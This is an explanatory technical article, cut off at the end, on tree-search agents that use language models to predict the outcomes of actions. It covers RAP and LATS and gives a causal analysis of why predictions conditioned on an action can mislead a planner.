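# Language models as world models in tree-search agents

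## How a tree-search agent uses a language model to predict outcomes

A tree-search agent is a program that chooses its next step by generating several possible futures, comparing them and taking the first step of the best one. Chess programs have worked this way for decades. They consider a move, then the possible replies, then the moves after those, and these branching sequences form the tree. The rules of chess determine exactly how each move changes the board, but a program that shops online, edits software or directs a household robot has no equivalent set of rules. Since 2023, researchers have tried to predict the effects of actions in such settings with a large language model, a system trained on a vast body of text to predict how a given text continues. The agent describes the current situation and a possible action in text, then uses the model's continuation as a prediction of what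 would happen next.

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from reward. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the position of the pieces or the page open in a browser. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next under an action, and a *reward* is a number that measures how good a step or a result is for the task. A *world model* is anything that takes a state and a candidate action and predicts the next state. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of world models that work in text, write the prediction as ŝ(t+1) = M(s(t), a(t)), where M is the world model and the hat marks a predicted state. The predicted state can be a web page, terminal output or a human user's reply. Their definition covers a general-purpose language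 model with a suitable prompt (the text that the model continues), a model fine-tuned on interaction logs, and a simulator whose code a model has written.

### The four phases of the search

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu et al., 2023) introduced one of the first designs of this kind, Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which uses a single unmodified language model. The usual way to get a plan from such a model was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its steps in order and never goes back. RAP also has the model write down the predicted state after each step, so the program can return to an earlier state and try a different step.

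Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand must rearrange coloured blocks into given stacks, is a clear test case. A state is a short paragraph that lists which block stands on which, which blocks have nothing on top of them and what the hand is holding. An action is one of four moves: pick up a block from the table, lift a block off another, put a block down on the table, or stack a block on another.

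RAP uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which repeats four phases and devotes more computation to branches that look promising. Each node is a state, and each edge is an action together with its transition. The program records N, the number of visits to a node, and Q(s, a), an estimate of the future reward from taking action a in state s.

The first phase is selection. Each iteration starts at the root, which is the state the agent is actually in, and walks down the existing tree until it reaches a node without children. At every node on the way it takes the action with the highest value of

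Q(s, a) + w · √( ln N(s) / N(child) )

Here N(s) is the number of visits to the current node, N(child) is the number of visits to the node that the action leads to, and w is a weight that the designer sets. The first term is larger for actions that have gone well, and the second is larger for children that the search has visited less often than their siblings. The rule is called UCT, for Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees.

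Suppose a node has 10 visits, w = 1, and two actions. Action A has Q = 0.6 after 6 visits, and action B has Q = 0.5 after 4. A scores 0.6 + √(2.303/6), which is 1.22, and B scores 0.5 + √(2.303/4), which is 1.26, so the search chooses B even though A has the higher Q. If that visit leaves B's Q unchanged, B's score drops to about 1.19 while A's rises to 1.23, and the next iteration chooses A. With w below roughly 0.72, the search would have chosen A the first time too.

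Next, in the expansion step, the program collects a fixed number of candidate actions at the node where the walk ended and uses the model to predict the state that would follow each one. Each predicted state becomes a new child node. In open-ended tasks such as maths problems, nobody can list all possible actions, so RAP samples a few from the model, and any action that isn't sampled is left out of the tree, however good it is.

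To estimate a new node's value, the program then runs a simulation from it, called a *rollout*. At each step of this simulation phase, the program generates several candidate actions, takes the one with the highest immediate reward, and predicts the next state. It repeats this until it reaches an end state or a depth limit. Textbook MCTS picks random actions here, but Hao and colleagues preferred the greedy rule because it is simple and less noisy. They also left out the parts of the reward that take long to compute. The program carries out no actions in the real environment during a rollout. It predicts each state from the previous predicted state, so an early mistake stays in the text used for later predictions.

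The last step is *backup*, which Hao and colleagues call back-propagation. The program passes the rewards back up the path and updates Q for every action along it. The formula for Q depends on the task. In the maths problems, Q is the highest average reward of any path found beyond the action. For example, if one path earned 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 and another earned 0.6 and 0.6, the averages are 0.7 and 0.6, so Q is 0.7. Because Q is a maximum, a single rollout with over-optimistic predictions can set its value, and no number of less favourable rollouts will lower it.

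After a set number of iterations (10 or 20 in the first Blocksworld trials), the program chooses a plan. It could choose the action with the highest Q value at each step from the root, or take the path to the most-visited leaf. Hao and colleagues found that returning the path with the highest reward from any single iteration often worked best. With this method, their model solved many puzzles that it failed when it wrote the plan directly.

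### One model, several queries

A language model can do nearly every job in this search, with an ordinary program calling it separately each time. For each call, the program assembles a text, sends it to the model and reads either the continuation or the probability of a particular continuation. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) distinguishes three roles: a policy (a rule for choosing actions), a transition model and an evaluator. A rollout only alternates among these roles, so it does not require a fourth.

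| Job | What goes into the query | What the program reads off |
|---|---|---|
| Propose actions | The task, the current state, solved examples | Several sampled candidate actions |
| Predict the next state | The current state, one action, worked examples of transitions | A text that describes the new state, or only the change |
| Continue the rollout | The newest predicted state, with fresh requests for actions and next states | A path to an end state or the depth limit |
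| Score the result | A state or a step, with a request for a judgement | A label, a probability or a degree of agreement |

In Blocksworld, the program uses the language model to predict transitions but not to propose actions, because it can work out the legal moves from the rules of the puzzle. Each type of move has its own transition prompt, which contains those rules and a few worked scenarios, each with a state, an action, a sentence about what changes and the resulting state. The prompt ends with the current state and the chosen action, and leaves the change blank. After the model fills in the change, the program updates the state description by adding the new conditions and removing those that no longer hold.

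The scoring query uses a different prompt, which contains complete solved puzzles followed by the current state, presented as a new puzzle without the history. The program takes the probability that the model assigns to the candidate move as the next line of the plan, then adds a bonus for every goal condition that the predicted state meets. The bonus therefore depends on the transition prediction being right.

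In the maths problems, proposing an action and predicting its result are less clearly separated. A state holds the quantities found so far, an action is a sub-question ("How old was he four years ago?"), and the next state adds the answer. The model proposes and answers sub-questions using one prompt with the same worked examples, but it does so in separate requests, and the program can sample several answers to one sub-question. The program multiplies the share of the most frequent answer by the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the sub-question is useful, and uses the product as a reward. Agreement among a model's own answers is stronger evidence of confidence than of truth, since a model can repeat the same error.

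RAP draws actions from p(a | s, c) and next states from p(s′ | s, a, c′), where c and c′ are two prompts and p is the same language model both times. The first expression is the probability of a text about what someone does, and the second is the probability of a text about what happens afterwards. When the model predicts the next state, it conditions on the candidate action as it does on any other text in the prompt, and nothing in the notation marks the action as the agent's own.

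### Predicted states and executed actions

MCTS can also use observed next states instead of predicted ones. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes LATS, which runs a similar search without a world model. LATS carries out each sampled action in the environment and stores the result. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that draw on more than one Wikipedia article, the actions are look-ups. In programming tasks, each action is a complete candidate solution, and the environment returns test results. On WebShop, an imitation store with 1.18 million products, the actions are searches and clicks. The language model still proposes actions and scores states, but it scores them after the environment has responded. When an attempt fails, the model also writes a short account of what went wrong, which LATS adds to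 later prompts.

To try a second action from the same node, the agent must first return to that node. Zhou and colleagues point out that in many language tasks, the program can do this simply by pasting the earlier text back into the prompt. This works for a maths problem, where the text is the whole state, but it cannot undo a purchase. The paper lists the ability to return to earlier states among the assumptions that limit the method.

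*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) applies best-first search to self-hosted copies of real websites. The search keeps a queue of states, always expands the one with the highest score and runs no rollouts. At each page, the model proposes up to five actions and the program executes them. A model that reads screenshots then rates each resulting page as a success, a failure or on the right track, and the program averages 20 such ratings. To revisit a page, the program resets the environment and repeats every click that led there, since the browser's back button can lose typed text and the scroll position. On VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 tasks on three such copies, the search raised the success rate of an agent based on GPT-4o from 18.9% to 26.4%. However, it relied on resetting the environment, which a live website does not allow.

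The WebDreamer agent of Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulates clicks before making them. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, they note that a single shopping site contains many actions that a program cannot easily undo, such as submitting an order, creating an account or changing privacy settings. The survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives more serious examples, including a financial trade and a dose of medication. Such actions are a problem for depth-first search, best-first search and MCTS with real execution, which all need to return to earlier states. Li's survey sorts tasks by whether actions can be undone. They can be in pure reasoning and code generation, sometimes can be in web navigation, household tasks and tool use, and cannot be in a persuasive conversation with a person.

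One approach is to keep acting on the real website but take more precautions. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) divides web actions into safe ones, which change only the temporary state of the page, and destructive ones, which change stored data. Before acting, the agent guesses the action's type from the kind of page element and its label, and it postpones destructive actions where it can. After acting, it inspects the network traffic, because requests that only fetch data are usually harmless, while those that submit or delete data usually are not. After a destructive action, it discards all earlier states and makes the current page the new root of the tree. It also tests each return to an earlier page in a parallel browser tab and abandons the attempt if the page no longer matches the stored snapshot. Dihan and colleagues reject MCTS here because rollouts and resets require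 too many resources. Their safeguards reduce the damage but do not eliminate it, because the network check can detect a destructive action, such as placing an order, only after it has happened.

The other response is to predict what a click would do without executing it, so there is nothing to undo. *R-WoM* (2025), a study of agents that operate a computer, uses a world model for this reason, simulating each candidate action several steps ahead before the agent commits to one. *WebATLAS* (2025) makes the same argument for web agents and adds that simulation is much faster than execution. Koh and colleagues also name a trained world model as one way to avoid destructive actions.

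A predicted outcome can be wrong in ways that the result of an executed action cannot. *WebATLAS* warns that language models are prone to inventing outcomes when asked to predict them, because they were not trained specifically as world models. Li adds a limit that better training would not remove. A model may know from common sense what happens when someone turns on a tap over a sealed sink, but it cannot know what a private database contains or what changed this morning. Li considers predicted transitions of little use where the outcome is certain or the action is easy to reverse, and most useful in dynamic environments, which are also where the prompt leaves out the most information.

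### The designs in current use

Li and colleagues find three uses for a text world model when an agent is choosing an action. In shallow lookahead, the agent proposes a few actions, the world model predicts the immediate result of each, and a scoring rule selects one. Deep tree search works as in RAP, with the world model predicting every transition. In verification, which needs no tree, an ordinary agent first chooses an action, and the world model predicts its consequence so that a judge can accept the action or send it back. The related *Lookahead-R* (2026) predicts whether a call to an external software tool would succeed, how long it would take and how useful the result would be, as a substitute that takes fewer resources than making the call.

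*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives typical MCTS settings by type of task. For autonomous agents, it lists state-action nodes in a "world-model tree", 20 to 50 rollouts and a depth that matches the length of the task, with RAP and LATS as the reference methods. Grouping the two methods under this label is misleading, because RAP predicts its states while LATS obtains them by acting. The paper also notes that in most search over reasoning steps, the next state is just the existing text with one more step added. Much of what the literature calls tree search with language models therefore involves no prediction about the world.

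Both kinds of planner are a small part of current work on agents. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, sorted 1,547 papers from 2024 to 2026 on agents for long tasks. Of the 182 papers on planning, 162 dealt mainly with breaking tasks into parts, 11 with world models and 9 with search. One person did the sorting, largely by keyword rules, and gave each paper a single label, so a paper that used search but mainly presented a new benchmark would not be counted under search. Even if the true counts were several times higher, search and world models would still be a minority of the papers.

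### Observing, intervening and the strict counterfactual

Every design that predicts outcomes depends on how it interprets the phrase "given this action", which has more than one meaning. In an *observational prediction*, P(outcome | action), it means what tends to follow when one sees the action in the data. Suppose that 20 of the 100 people in a village are ill this morning, that 16 of the ill and 4 of the healthy go to the doctor, and that no treatment works by tonight. Of the 20 visitors, 80% are ill tonight, compared with 5% of the 80 who stayed at home. Someone who watches the waiting room can therefore predict illness from visits rather well.

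Now suppose the surgery door is locked, so everybody stays at home. Then 20% of people are ill tonight, not 5%, because staying at home does not make anyone well. The 20% figure is an *interventional prediction*, P(outcome | do(action)), where "do" means that something from outside sets the action, regardless of its usual causes. The two figures differ because illness this morning affects both who visits the doctor and who is ill tonight. Such a factor is called a *confounder* when it is hidden from whoever makes the prediction.

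A *counterfactual* in the strict sense concerns a single case that has already happened. Suppose Anna was ill, saw the doctor and was well by Friday. The counterfactual question is whether she would have been well by Friday if she had stayed at home, with the same infection and the same chance events that week. Neither percentage holds those events fixed. Li and colleagues describe the role of a text world model as "explicitly counterfactual", meaning that it predicts how the state would change if the agent took the action. In the stricter vocabulary that is an interventional question, because the agent has not yet acted and there is no actual outcome to compare with the prediction.

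A planner needs the interventional answer, meaning what would happen if it took a given action, because the search itself chooses the action. LATS and the web search of Koh and colleagues get that answer by taking the action and recording what follows. RAP instead has a language model predict the outcome by continuing a text. In Blocksworld the difference hardly matters, because the prompt describes the whole state and the rules settle the result, so no hidden factor can influence both the move and its outcome. In other tasks, hidden factors can distort the prediction. Suppose an agent handles complaints and is considering passing one to a manager. In written records, the complaints that reach a manager are mostly ones that were already going badly, and many end with a furious customer. A model that has learned this pattern might predict a furious customer after "the agent passes the complaint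 to the manager", even where the manager would have calmed things down. Backup would then carry the low score up the tree, and the search would avoid a step that helps.

When a language model continues a text after a candidate action, it may describe what tends to accompany such actions in its training text rather than the effect of the agent's own action. Whether language models make this mistake, and under what conditions, is a question for formal and experimental work.

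## What formal analysis shows about predictions given an action

A model can fit its training records perfectly and still predict with certainty an outcome that has only a 50% chance. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues show this in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) with an example small enough to work out by hand. Formal analyses of this kind specify every cause and probability in an invented world, then derive what an ideal predictor would learn from records of that world. The predictor has unlimited data and makes no training errors, so any remaining mistake comes from the question it is answering.

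### The prize and the frog

One of two closed boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert learns where the prize is and opens that box. The records include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

Let Θ be the box with the prize, A the box that the expert opens and O its contents. The whole world then fits in three lines:

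- P(Θ = 1) = P(Θ = 2) = 1/2
- P(A = a | Θ = θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise
- O is the prize if A = Θ, and the frog otherwise

Someone who watches the expert open box 1 can infer where the prize was. By Bayes' rule,

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 · 1/2) / (1 · 1/2 + 0 · 1/2) = 1

The prediction for the contents weights each arrangement by its probability given the action:

P(prize | A = 1) = Σθ P(prize | A = 1, θ) · P(θ | A = 1) = 1 · 1 + 0 · 0 = 1

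Now suppose an agent that does not know where the prize is opens box 1. Its choice has no connection with Θ, so P(θ | do(A = 1)) is simply P(θ), and

P(prize | do(A = 1)) = Σθ P(prize | A = 1, θ) · P(θ) = 1 · 1/2 + 0 · 1/2 = 1/2

This calculation is called the *back-door adjustment*, after the path A ← Θ → O, which runs from the action back to its hidden cause and then to the outcome. The adjustment removes the influence of that path by weighting each arrangement by P(θ) instead of P(θ | a), which is the only difference between the two calculations.

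An agent that relies on the observational answer, 1, treats its own choice as evidence about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this error *self-delusion*. The same model predicts a prize in box 2 if the agent opens box 2. Both predictions are correct about the expert, but they cannot both be correct about the agent, since there is only one prize.

The error can grow when actions repeat. Ortega and colleagues also describe a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose an agent that imitates this expert pulls arm 3 and loses. If the model treats the pull as the expert's, the pull favours "arm 3 is best" over "arm 1 is best" by 6 to 1, while the loss favours arm 1 by only 3 to 1. The odds of arm 3 over arm 1 therefore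 double after a loss. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, only the loss counts as evidence, and the odds fall to a third of their previous value. In one simulated run shown in the paper, the imitating agent pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although arm 1 was the best.

### The same error in a search tree

The following search tree illustrates the prize-or-frog example from Ortega and colleagues, though their paper does not build a search on it. The prize is worth +1 and the frog −1. The agent can open box 1, open box 2, or look inside the boxes before opening one. Looking subtracts 0.2 from its reward. Suppose the model correctly predicts the effect of looking.

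| First action | Value from P(outcome \| action) | Value from P(outcome \| do(action)) |
|---|---|---|
| Open a box blind | 1 | 0 |
| Look, then open | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With the observational model, every rollout that starts with blind opening ends with a prize, so backup gives that branch a value of 1. The search therefore opens a box blind, giving up an expected 0.8 to save 0.2. Further iterations do not help, because they draw from the same wrong distribution. In effect, the search picks the action that would be the best news, a pattern philosophers discuss as evidential decision theory. The mistake occurs for any price of looking between 0 and 1.

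The prediction can also be wrong without changing the decision. Suppose the expert opened the right box only with probability q. The model then predicts a prize with probability q and values blind opening at 2q − 1. The search opens blind only if this value is greater than 0.8, so q must exceed 0.9. If q is 0.8, the model values blind opening at 0.6 instead of its true value of 0, but the search still looks first. A biased prediction changes the choice only if the bias is larger than the margin between the options.

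### When observing and intervening agree

Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, lists three conditions under which P(outcome | history, action) equals P(outcome | history, do(action)):

- *Consistency* means that the outcome recorded after an action is the one that setting the action from outside would have produced.
- *Exchangeability* means that, among cases with the same recorded history, those where someone took the action do not differ from the rest in what the action would lead to.
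- *Positivity* means that the action has some chance of appearing in the records after that history.

The prize-or-frog records violate exchangeability, because the cases where the expert opened box 1 are exactly those where box 1 held the prize.

A search tree can satisfy exchangeability in two main ways. One is to include in the node's state everything that influenced the action in the data. Once the state includes the fact that the prize is in box 1, the expert's choice adds no information, and P(prize | Θ = 1, A = 1) equals P(prize | Θ = 1, do(A = 1)). This is why both models in the table give the same value for looking. The other way is to randomise the actions in the data. If the box to open had been chosen by a coin flip, P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) would have been 1/2, and the ordinary prediction would have equalled the interventional one.

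An incomplete state is not enough to cause the error. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, proves that the two predictions agree as long as the recorded behaviour policy used only the recorded history, even if some of the physics is hidden from the model. Suppose a robot pushes a block of unknown weight. If the recorded controller had no information about the weight either, the model's prediction is uncertain but unbiased. If a human operator had lifted the block beforehand and pushed heavy blocks harder, a hard push would be evidence of a heavy block, and the model's prediction for a hard push would be partly a prediction about heavy blocks.

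In Blocksworld, the written state and the move determine the next state, so the two predictions of it agree whatever the behaviour policy was. The same is true of a maths sub-question whose answer follows from the quantities already written down. A model can still predict such transitions badly, especially for moves that are rare in its training text, but confounding does not cause these errors.

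Many real tasks fall between these cases because the text partly reveals the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues argue that the difference between the two predictions is small if the observations are informative enough about what the expert knew. This result is less reassuring for a tree search than for an agent that only imitates. Suppose a note in the node's text points to box 1, and such notes are right 95% of the time. For opening box 1, the observational prediction is 1 and the interventional one is 0.95. For opening box 2, the observational prediction is also 1, because the expert never opened the wrong box, but the interventional one is 0.05. An imitating agent would open box 2 only 5% of the time. A search that samples five candidate actions from the same model would include box 2 in about 23% of cases, and would then value it as highly as box 1.

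### What the records leave open

The records alone cannot show whether exchangeability holds. Yu proves this with two worlds that produce identical data. In both, a hidden coin Z lands on 0 or 1, and the person in the records sees it and sets the action A equal to Z. The outcome equals A in the first world and Z in the second. Either way, half the records have action 0 and outcome 0, and the other half have action 1 and outcome 1. If an agent that cannot see the coin sets A to 1, outcome 1 is certain in the first world but has probability 1/2 in the second.

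Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in the survey *Causal Machine Learning*, call a causal quantity identifiable if it can be computed from purely statistical quantities. The effect of the action in Yu's worlds is not identifiable, so more records of the same kind would not reveal it and, as Yu notes, neither would a larger model. *Do-JEPA* (2026), a paper on world models for planning, points out that a model can fit held-out records while attributing an effect to the wrong cause, so testing on those records cannot expose the problem. Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, derive a lower bound on the error that even the best observational predictor makes when an agent intervenes.

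Missing actions cause a separate problem. In another pair of worlds, Yu assumes that the records contain only action 0, which pays 1/2. Action 1 would pay 1 in the first world and 0 in the second. If an agent that learns only from these records takes action 1 with probability p, it falls short of the best choice by an average of (1 − p)/2 in the first world and p/2 in the second, so it loses at least 1/4 in at least one of them. A single trial of action 1 would show which world the agent is in.

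A little variation in the recorded actions is enough in principle to learn what other actions would do, but the predictions may still be poor in practice. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) studies a setting where the recorded controller adds random noise of size σ to its usual action. A predictor whose avoidable error on the recorded behaviour is δ can have an error of δ/σ² on more varied actions. If σ is 0.1, an error that looks negligible in the records can be a hundred times larger for the actions a planner might want to compare. With no noise, predictors that fit the records equally well can disagree about every other action.

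### Sampling the hidden fact first

The back-door adjustment also suggests a way to fix the search. Before branching on actions, the program draws the hidden fact from its probability distribution given what the agent knows so far. It then simulates every candidate action under that same draw, repeats the process with new draws and averages the results for each action. In the box example, half the draws put the prize in box 1. Opening box 1 earns +1 in those draws and −1 in the others, so its average is 0, the correct value. The ordinary search goes wrong because the program fixes the action first and the model then fills in a hidden fact that fits it.

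Ortega and colleagues use the same order to choose actions. Their agent first samples a possible hidden fact and then takes the action that the expert would take if it were true, a method called Thompson sampling. Yang and colleagues apply the order to prediction. Their model uses the robot's history to infer a physical situation, including unseen properties such as mass and friction, and then simulates all candidate actions in that same situation. This also makes comparisons less noisy. If the outcomes of two actions have correlation ρ across situations, sharing the situation multiplies the variance of their estimated difference by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to a tenth. *Do-JEPA* gets a similar comparison from a simulator by saving its full state and running it forward twice with different actions and the same random noise.

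A language-model agent could do the equivalent by having the model write out the hidden circumstances before the candidate action appears in the prompt. The mathematics supports this order but does not guarantee that the model would generate each circumstance with the right probability.

The program must also avoid choosing actions based on information the agent will not have. If it picks the best box separately for each draw, opening a box without looking scores 1 again, because every draw has a prize in one of the boxes. The program must average each action's score over the draws, then choose a single action. Choosing separately for each draw is right only when the agent will have learned the hidden fact before it acts, as it does after looking.

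The repair also needs information that the records may not contain. The back-door formula uses P(O | θ, a) for every combination of hidden fact and action, including opening box 1 when the prize is in box 2. The expert never does that, so no record shows what would happen. Ortega and colleagues can supply the missing probabilities because they specified the world themselves.

### Causally correct partial models

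In *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) analysed the same error in planners that learn a world model from an agent's past behaviour. Many such planners use a *partial model*, which predicts rewards or other selected results without generating everything the agent would see along the way. This takes less computation, but anything the agent saw that the model leaves out can act as a confounder.

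In one example, an agent that visits a forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly, each with probability 1/2. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. The agent can also stay at home and earn 0.6. A partial model predicts the reward from the sequence of actions alone, without information about which bear the agent met. If the training data come from an agent that mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies, the model predicts a reward close to 1 for "visit the forest, hug", and the search chooses the forest. The interventional value of that sequence, which is the expected reward from hugging whichever bear appears, is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−0.5) = 0.25. Even an agent that sees the bear before deciding whether to hug it can expect only 0.5, so it should stay at home.

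The prediction is less accurate when the past agent made better choices. If that agent chose correctly with probability q for either bear, the model's estimate of the hug's value is q − 0.5(1 − q), which exceeds the 0.6 for staying at home once q is above about 0.73. Rezende and colleagues generated 500 random behaviour policies for the forest and found the same pattern, with the plain partial model being more over-optimistic for better policies. Data from skilled people could therefore mislead a planner more than data from unskilled people.

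The proposed repair adds a small variable that carries all the influence of the agent's observations on its action. One choice is the *intended action*, which the agent selects before a random device occasionally replaces it with another. The model first predicts the intention, then predicts the result from both the intention and the executed action. In the search tree, the intention becomes a chance node just before the agent's decision, and the program averages over its possible values. With a well-trained past agent, half the branches have the intention "hug", which signals a teddy, and half have "run", which signals a grizzly. The best action earns 1 with the teddy and 0 with the grizzly, so the forest is worth 0.5 and the search selects staying at home. The random replacements are essential because without them the data would never include cases where the agent intends to run but hugs.

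Rezende and colleagues tested this with expectimax, a search that takes the maximum at the agent's decisions and the average at chance nodes. Only the plain partial model failed the forest task, at search depths of three or more. In a version of Pac-Man, it earned visibly less reward than the corrected model with both expectimax and MCTS. The MCTS variant came from MuZero, a planning program that learns a partial model, and some of the variant's features reduced the effect of the model's errors. A partial model's estimate for the first action alone is correct because no hidden observation has yet influenced a choice, so a shallow search that relies on that estimate makes smaller errors.

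According to the analysis, a model that generates every observation in full avoids the problem, although it runs more slowly. This result assumes that the past agent acted only on observations that the model also receives. It does not establish that a language model that writes out complete web pages avoids the problem, because the people whose actions appear in its training text also acted on things that they saw, remembered or heard and never wrote down.

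### When the later moves belong to someone else

If the state is written out in full, hidden information can't distort the prediction of the next state, but the value of an action also depends on the moves that follow it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows how those later moves can mislead an agent even when it knows everything about the world.

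In the three-cards game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds earn a reward of 1. Any sequence that starts with a heart earns 1 with probability 1/2, and every other sequence earns 0. The training data come from players who choose at random. After an opening diamond, such a player chooses two more diamonds with probability 1/2 · 1/2, so the expected reward is 1/4, compared with 1/2 after an opening heart. With the best later play, an opening diamond always earns 1.

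Douglas and colleagues study an agent that asks the model which action a winning player would have taken. Among the random players, the probability of opening with a diamond and winning is 1/2 · 1/4 = 1/8, and the probability of opening with a heart and winning is 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4. The model therefore gives P(diamond | win) = 1/3 and P(heart | win) = 2/3, and the agent usually opens with a heart. But if it did open with a diamond, it would keep playing diamonds, because every winner who opened that way did so. The agent undervalues the diamond opening because the prediction is based on the random players' later moves instead of its own. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*.

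Their measure of the error compares the policy in each state with the same policy conditioned on a win. It sums the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, over all states. The sum is zero only if conditioning on a win does not change the policy.

A tree search can avoid this error by choosing the later moves itself. Suppose the search expands a certain number of moves, takes the maximum at each of the agent's decisions, and estimates everything further on with rollouts that follow the random players:

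| Moves expanded | Value of diamond | Value of heart | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | Heart |
| Two | 1/2 | 1/2 | Tie |
| Three | 1 | 1/2 | Diamond |

When the search expands all three moves, it compares a third diamond (worth 1) with a third heart (worth 0) and keeps the 1. It backs that value up to the second decision and then to the first, so it chooses a diamond as the opening move. When it expands only one move, the rollouts fill in the remaining moves as the random players would, and the search picks the heart.

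In a longer version of the game, suppose the recorded players make each necessary move with probability p, and r such moves remain beyond the expanded tree. The search then estimates the good plan's value as pʳ. With p = 0.9, the tree must extend far enough to leave at most six necessary moves for the plan to beat a sure 1/2, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. Rollouts that imitate fairly competent people can therefore support plans of moderate length, but they undervalue long plans that a single mistake would ruin.

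Searching more moves ahead corrects predictor-policy incoherence, because the program replaces the recorded players' choices with its own. But it can make self-delusion worse, as in the forest example, because each further action is another choice that the model may treat as evidence about a hidden fact, even though the choice carries no information about it.

### Retraining on the model's own actions

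Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining removes predictor-policy incoherence. In each round, the agent acts, the program keeps only the attempts that earned the reward, and the model learns to act as the agent did in those attempts. If πₖ is the policy after k rounds, the next policy is

πₖ₊₁(a | s) = P(a | s, reward) under πₖ

In the three-cards game, the first round lowers the probability of a diamond opening from 1/2 to 1/3. After that round, another diamond always follows an opening diamond, since no other continuation wins. An opening diamond then always wins and an opening heart wins half the time, so each further round doubles the odds of a diamond opening. Its probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, approaching 1.

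The theorem assumes a finite number of states, actions and steps, a fully observable state, and a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end. The starting policy must give every action nonzero probability in every state. If no recorded player had ever chosen three diamonds, the diamond opening would never win and would disappear after one round. The model must also learn each new policy exactly. Even then, the proof guarantees the best policy only in the limit, and progress can be slow. If two actions succeed with probabilities 0.51 and 0.50, each round multiplies the odds between them by 1.02, and going from even odds to 10 to 1 takes about 116 rounds.

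Self-delusion needs a different argument. Suppose we shuffle the boxes, let the agent open one without knowing where the prize is, and record what it finds. Half the new records show a prize, so a model retrained on them predicts a 1/2 chance of finding it. Douglas and colleagues require that the hidden fact be drawn afresh, independently of the agent's action, and that the recorded outcome be the real one. They also tried retraining on small games.

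Training the new model on simulated outcomes would not work, because the old model would predict a prize every time and the new one would learn the same error. Ortega and colleagues similarly argue that if a language model's output is added to its training data, retraining reinforces its delusions.

The new data only need to replace part of the old data. If a share f of the records comes from the agent's own blind openings and the rest from the expert, the model predicts a prize with probability 1 − f/2 and values blind opening at 1 − f. In the tree with the 0.2 penalty for looking, the search chooses correctly once f exceeds 0.2, even though the model's prediction is still wrong. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) gives a more careful method for combining the two sources, with a proof that it is correct even if the recorded policy relied on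 hidden information.

These remedies all require the agent to act in the real environment or a faithful copy of it. But an agent simulates purchases or medical doses because it cannot try them freely. Ortega and colleagues describe an alternative in which an expert who knows the hidden fact follows the agent's attempts and shows what the expert would have done at each step. They consider the problem open when only old recordings are available and nobody can say what the expert knew.

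### How often real tasks have this structure

A proof that two worlds can produce the same records does not show how many real tasks resemble them. *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (2022), a paper on learning from recorded behaviour, gives precision medicine and autonomous driving as examples of data where the person acting knew things that the records omit. Both are plausible, since a doctor sees the patient and a driver sees the road. But the paper uses them to motivate an assumption and does not measure how much the missing information changes the predictions. Ortega and colleagues suggest that self-delusion may have little effect in many domains because the observations reveal most of what matters, but they do not measure this either.

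Estimating the bias would require knowing, for a sample of web, household or customer-service tasks, what people knew when they acted, how much of that knowledge appears in the text, and whether the bias was large enough to change which action ranked best. The theorems also describe an ideal predictor that learns from one kind of record. A language model's training text includes many records of what people did, but also rules, instructions and explanations of how things work, including why opening a box does not put a prize in it. The theorems about the boxes do not determine which of these a model draws on when it continues a text after "the agent opens box 1".

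## What a text continuation says about an action not yet taken

Suppose a tree-search agent has the settings page of an online shop open and is considering the action "click Delete account". The agent puts this action into a prompt and has a language model predict the next state. What that prediction means depends on how the designers built the model and what text they trained it on.

In a hypothetical example, a shop refuses to delete accounts with unpaid invoices and shows an error message instead. One account in five has an unpaid invoice. The settings page doesn't mention invoices, but the shop emails reminders, so customers who owe money usually know it. Only 1% of them click "Delete account", compared with 5% of other customers. The agent cannot read the emails, and its owner is as likely to owe money as any other customer. If the agent clicks, the probability of an error is therefore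 20%, which is the interventional prediction the search needs.

### A pretrained model continues a document

A pretrained model has learned only to predict text, so it continues a prompt the way documents in its training data continue. People tend to write "I clicked Delete account" when something has gone wrong. Suppose 200 customers who owe money click the button and see an error, while 4,000 others delete their accounts without trouble. If one in ten of the first group complains in a forum and one in a thousand of the second group mentions the deletion online, there will be 20 reports of an error and 4 of a success. A model that fits these texts perfectly would predict an error with probability 83%.

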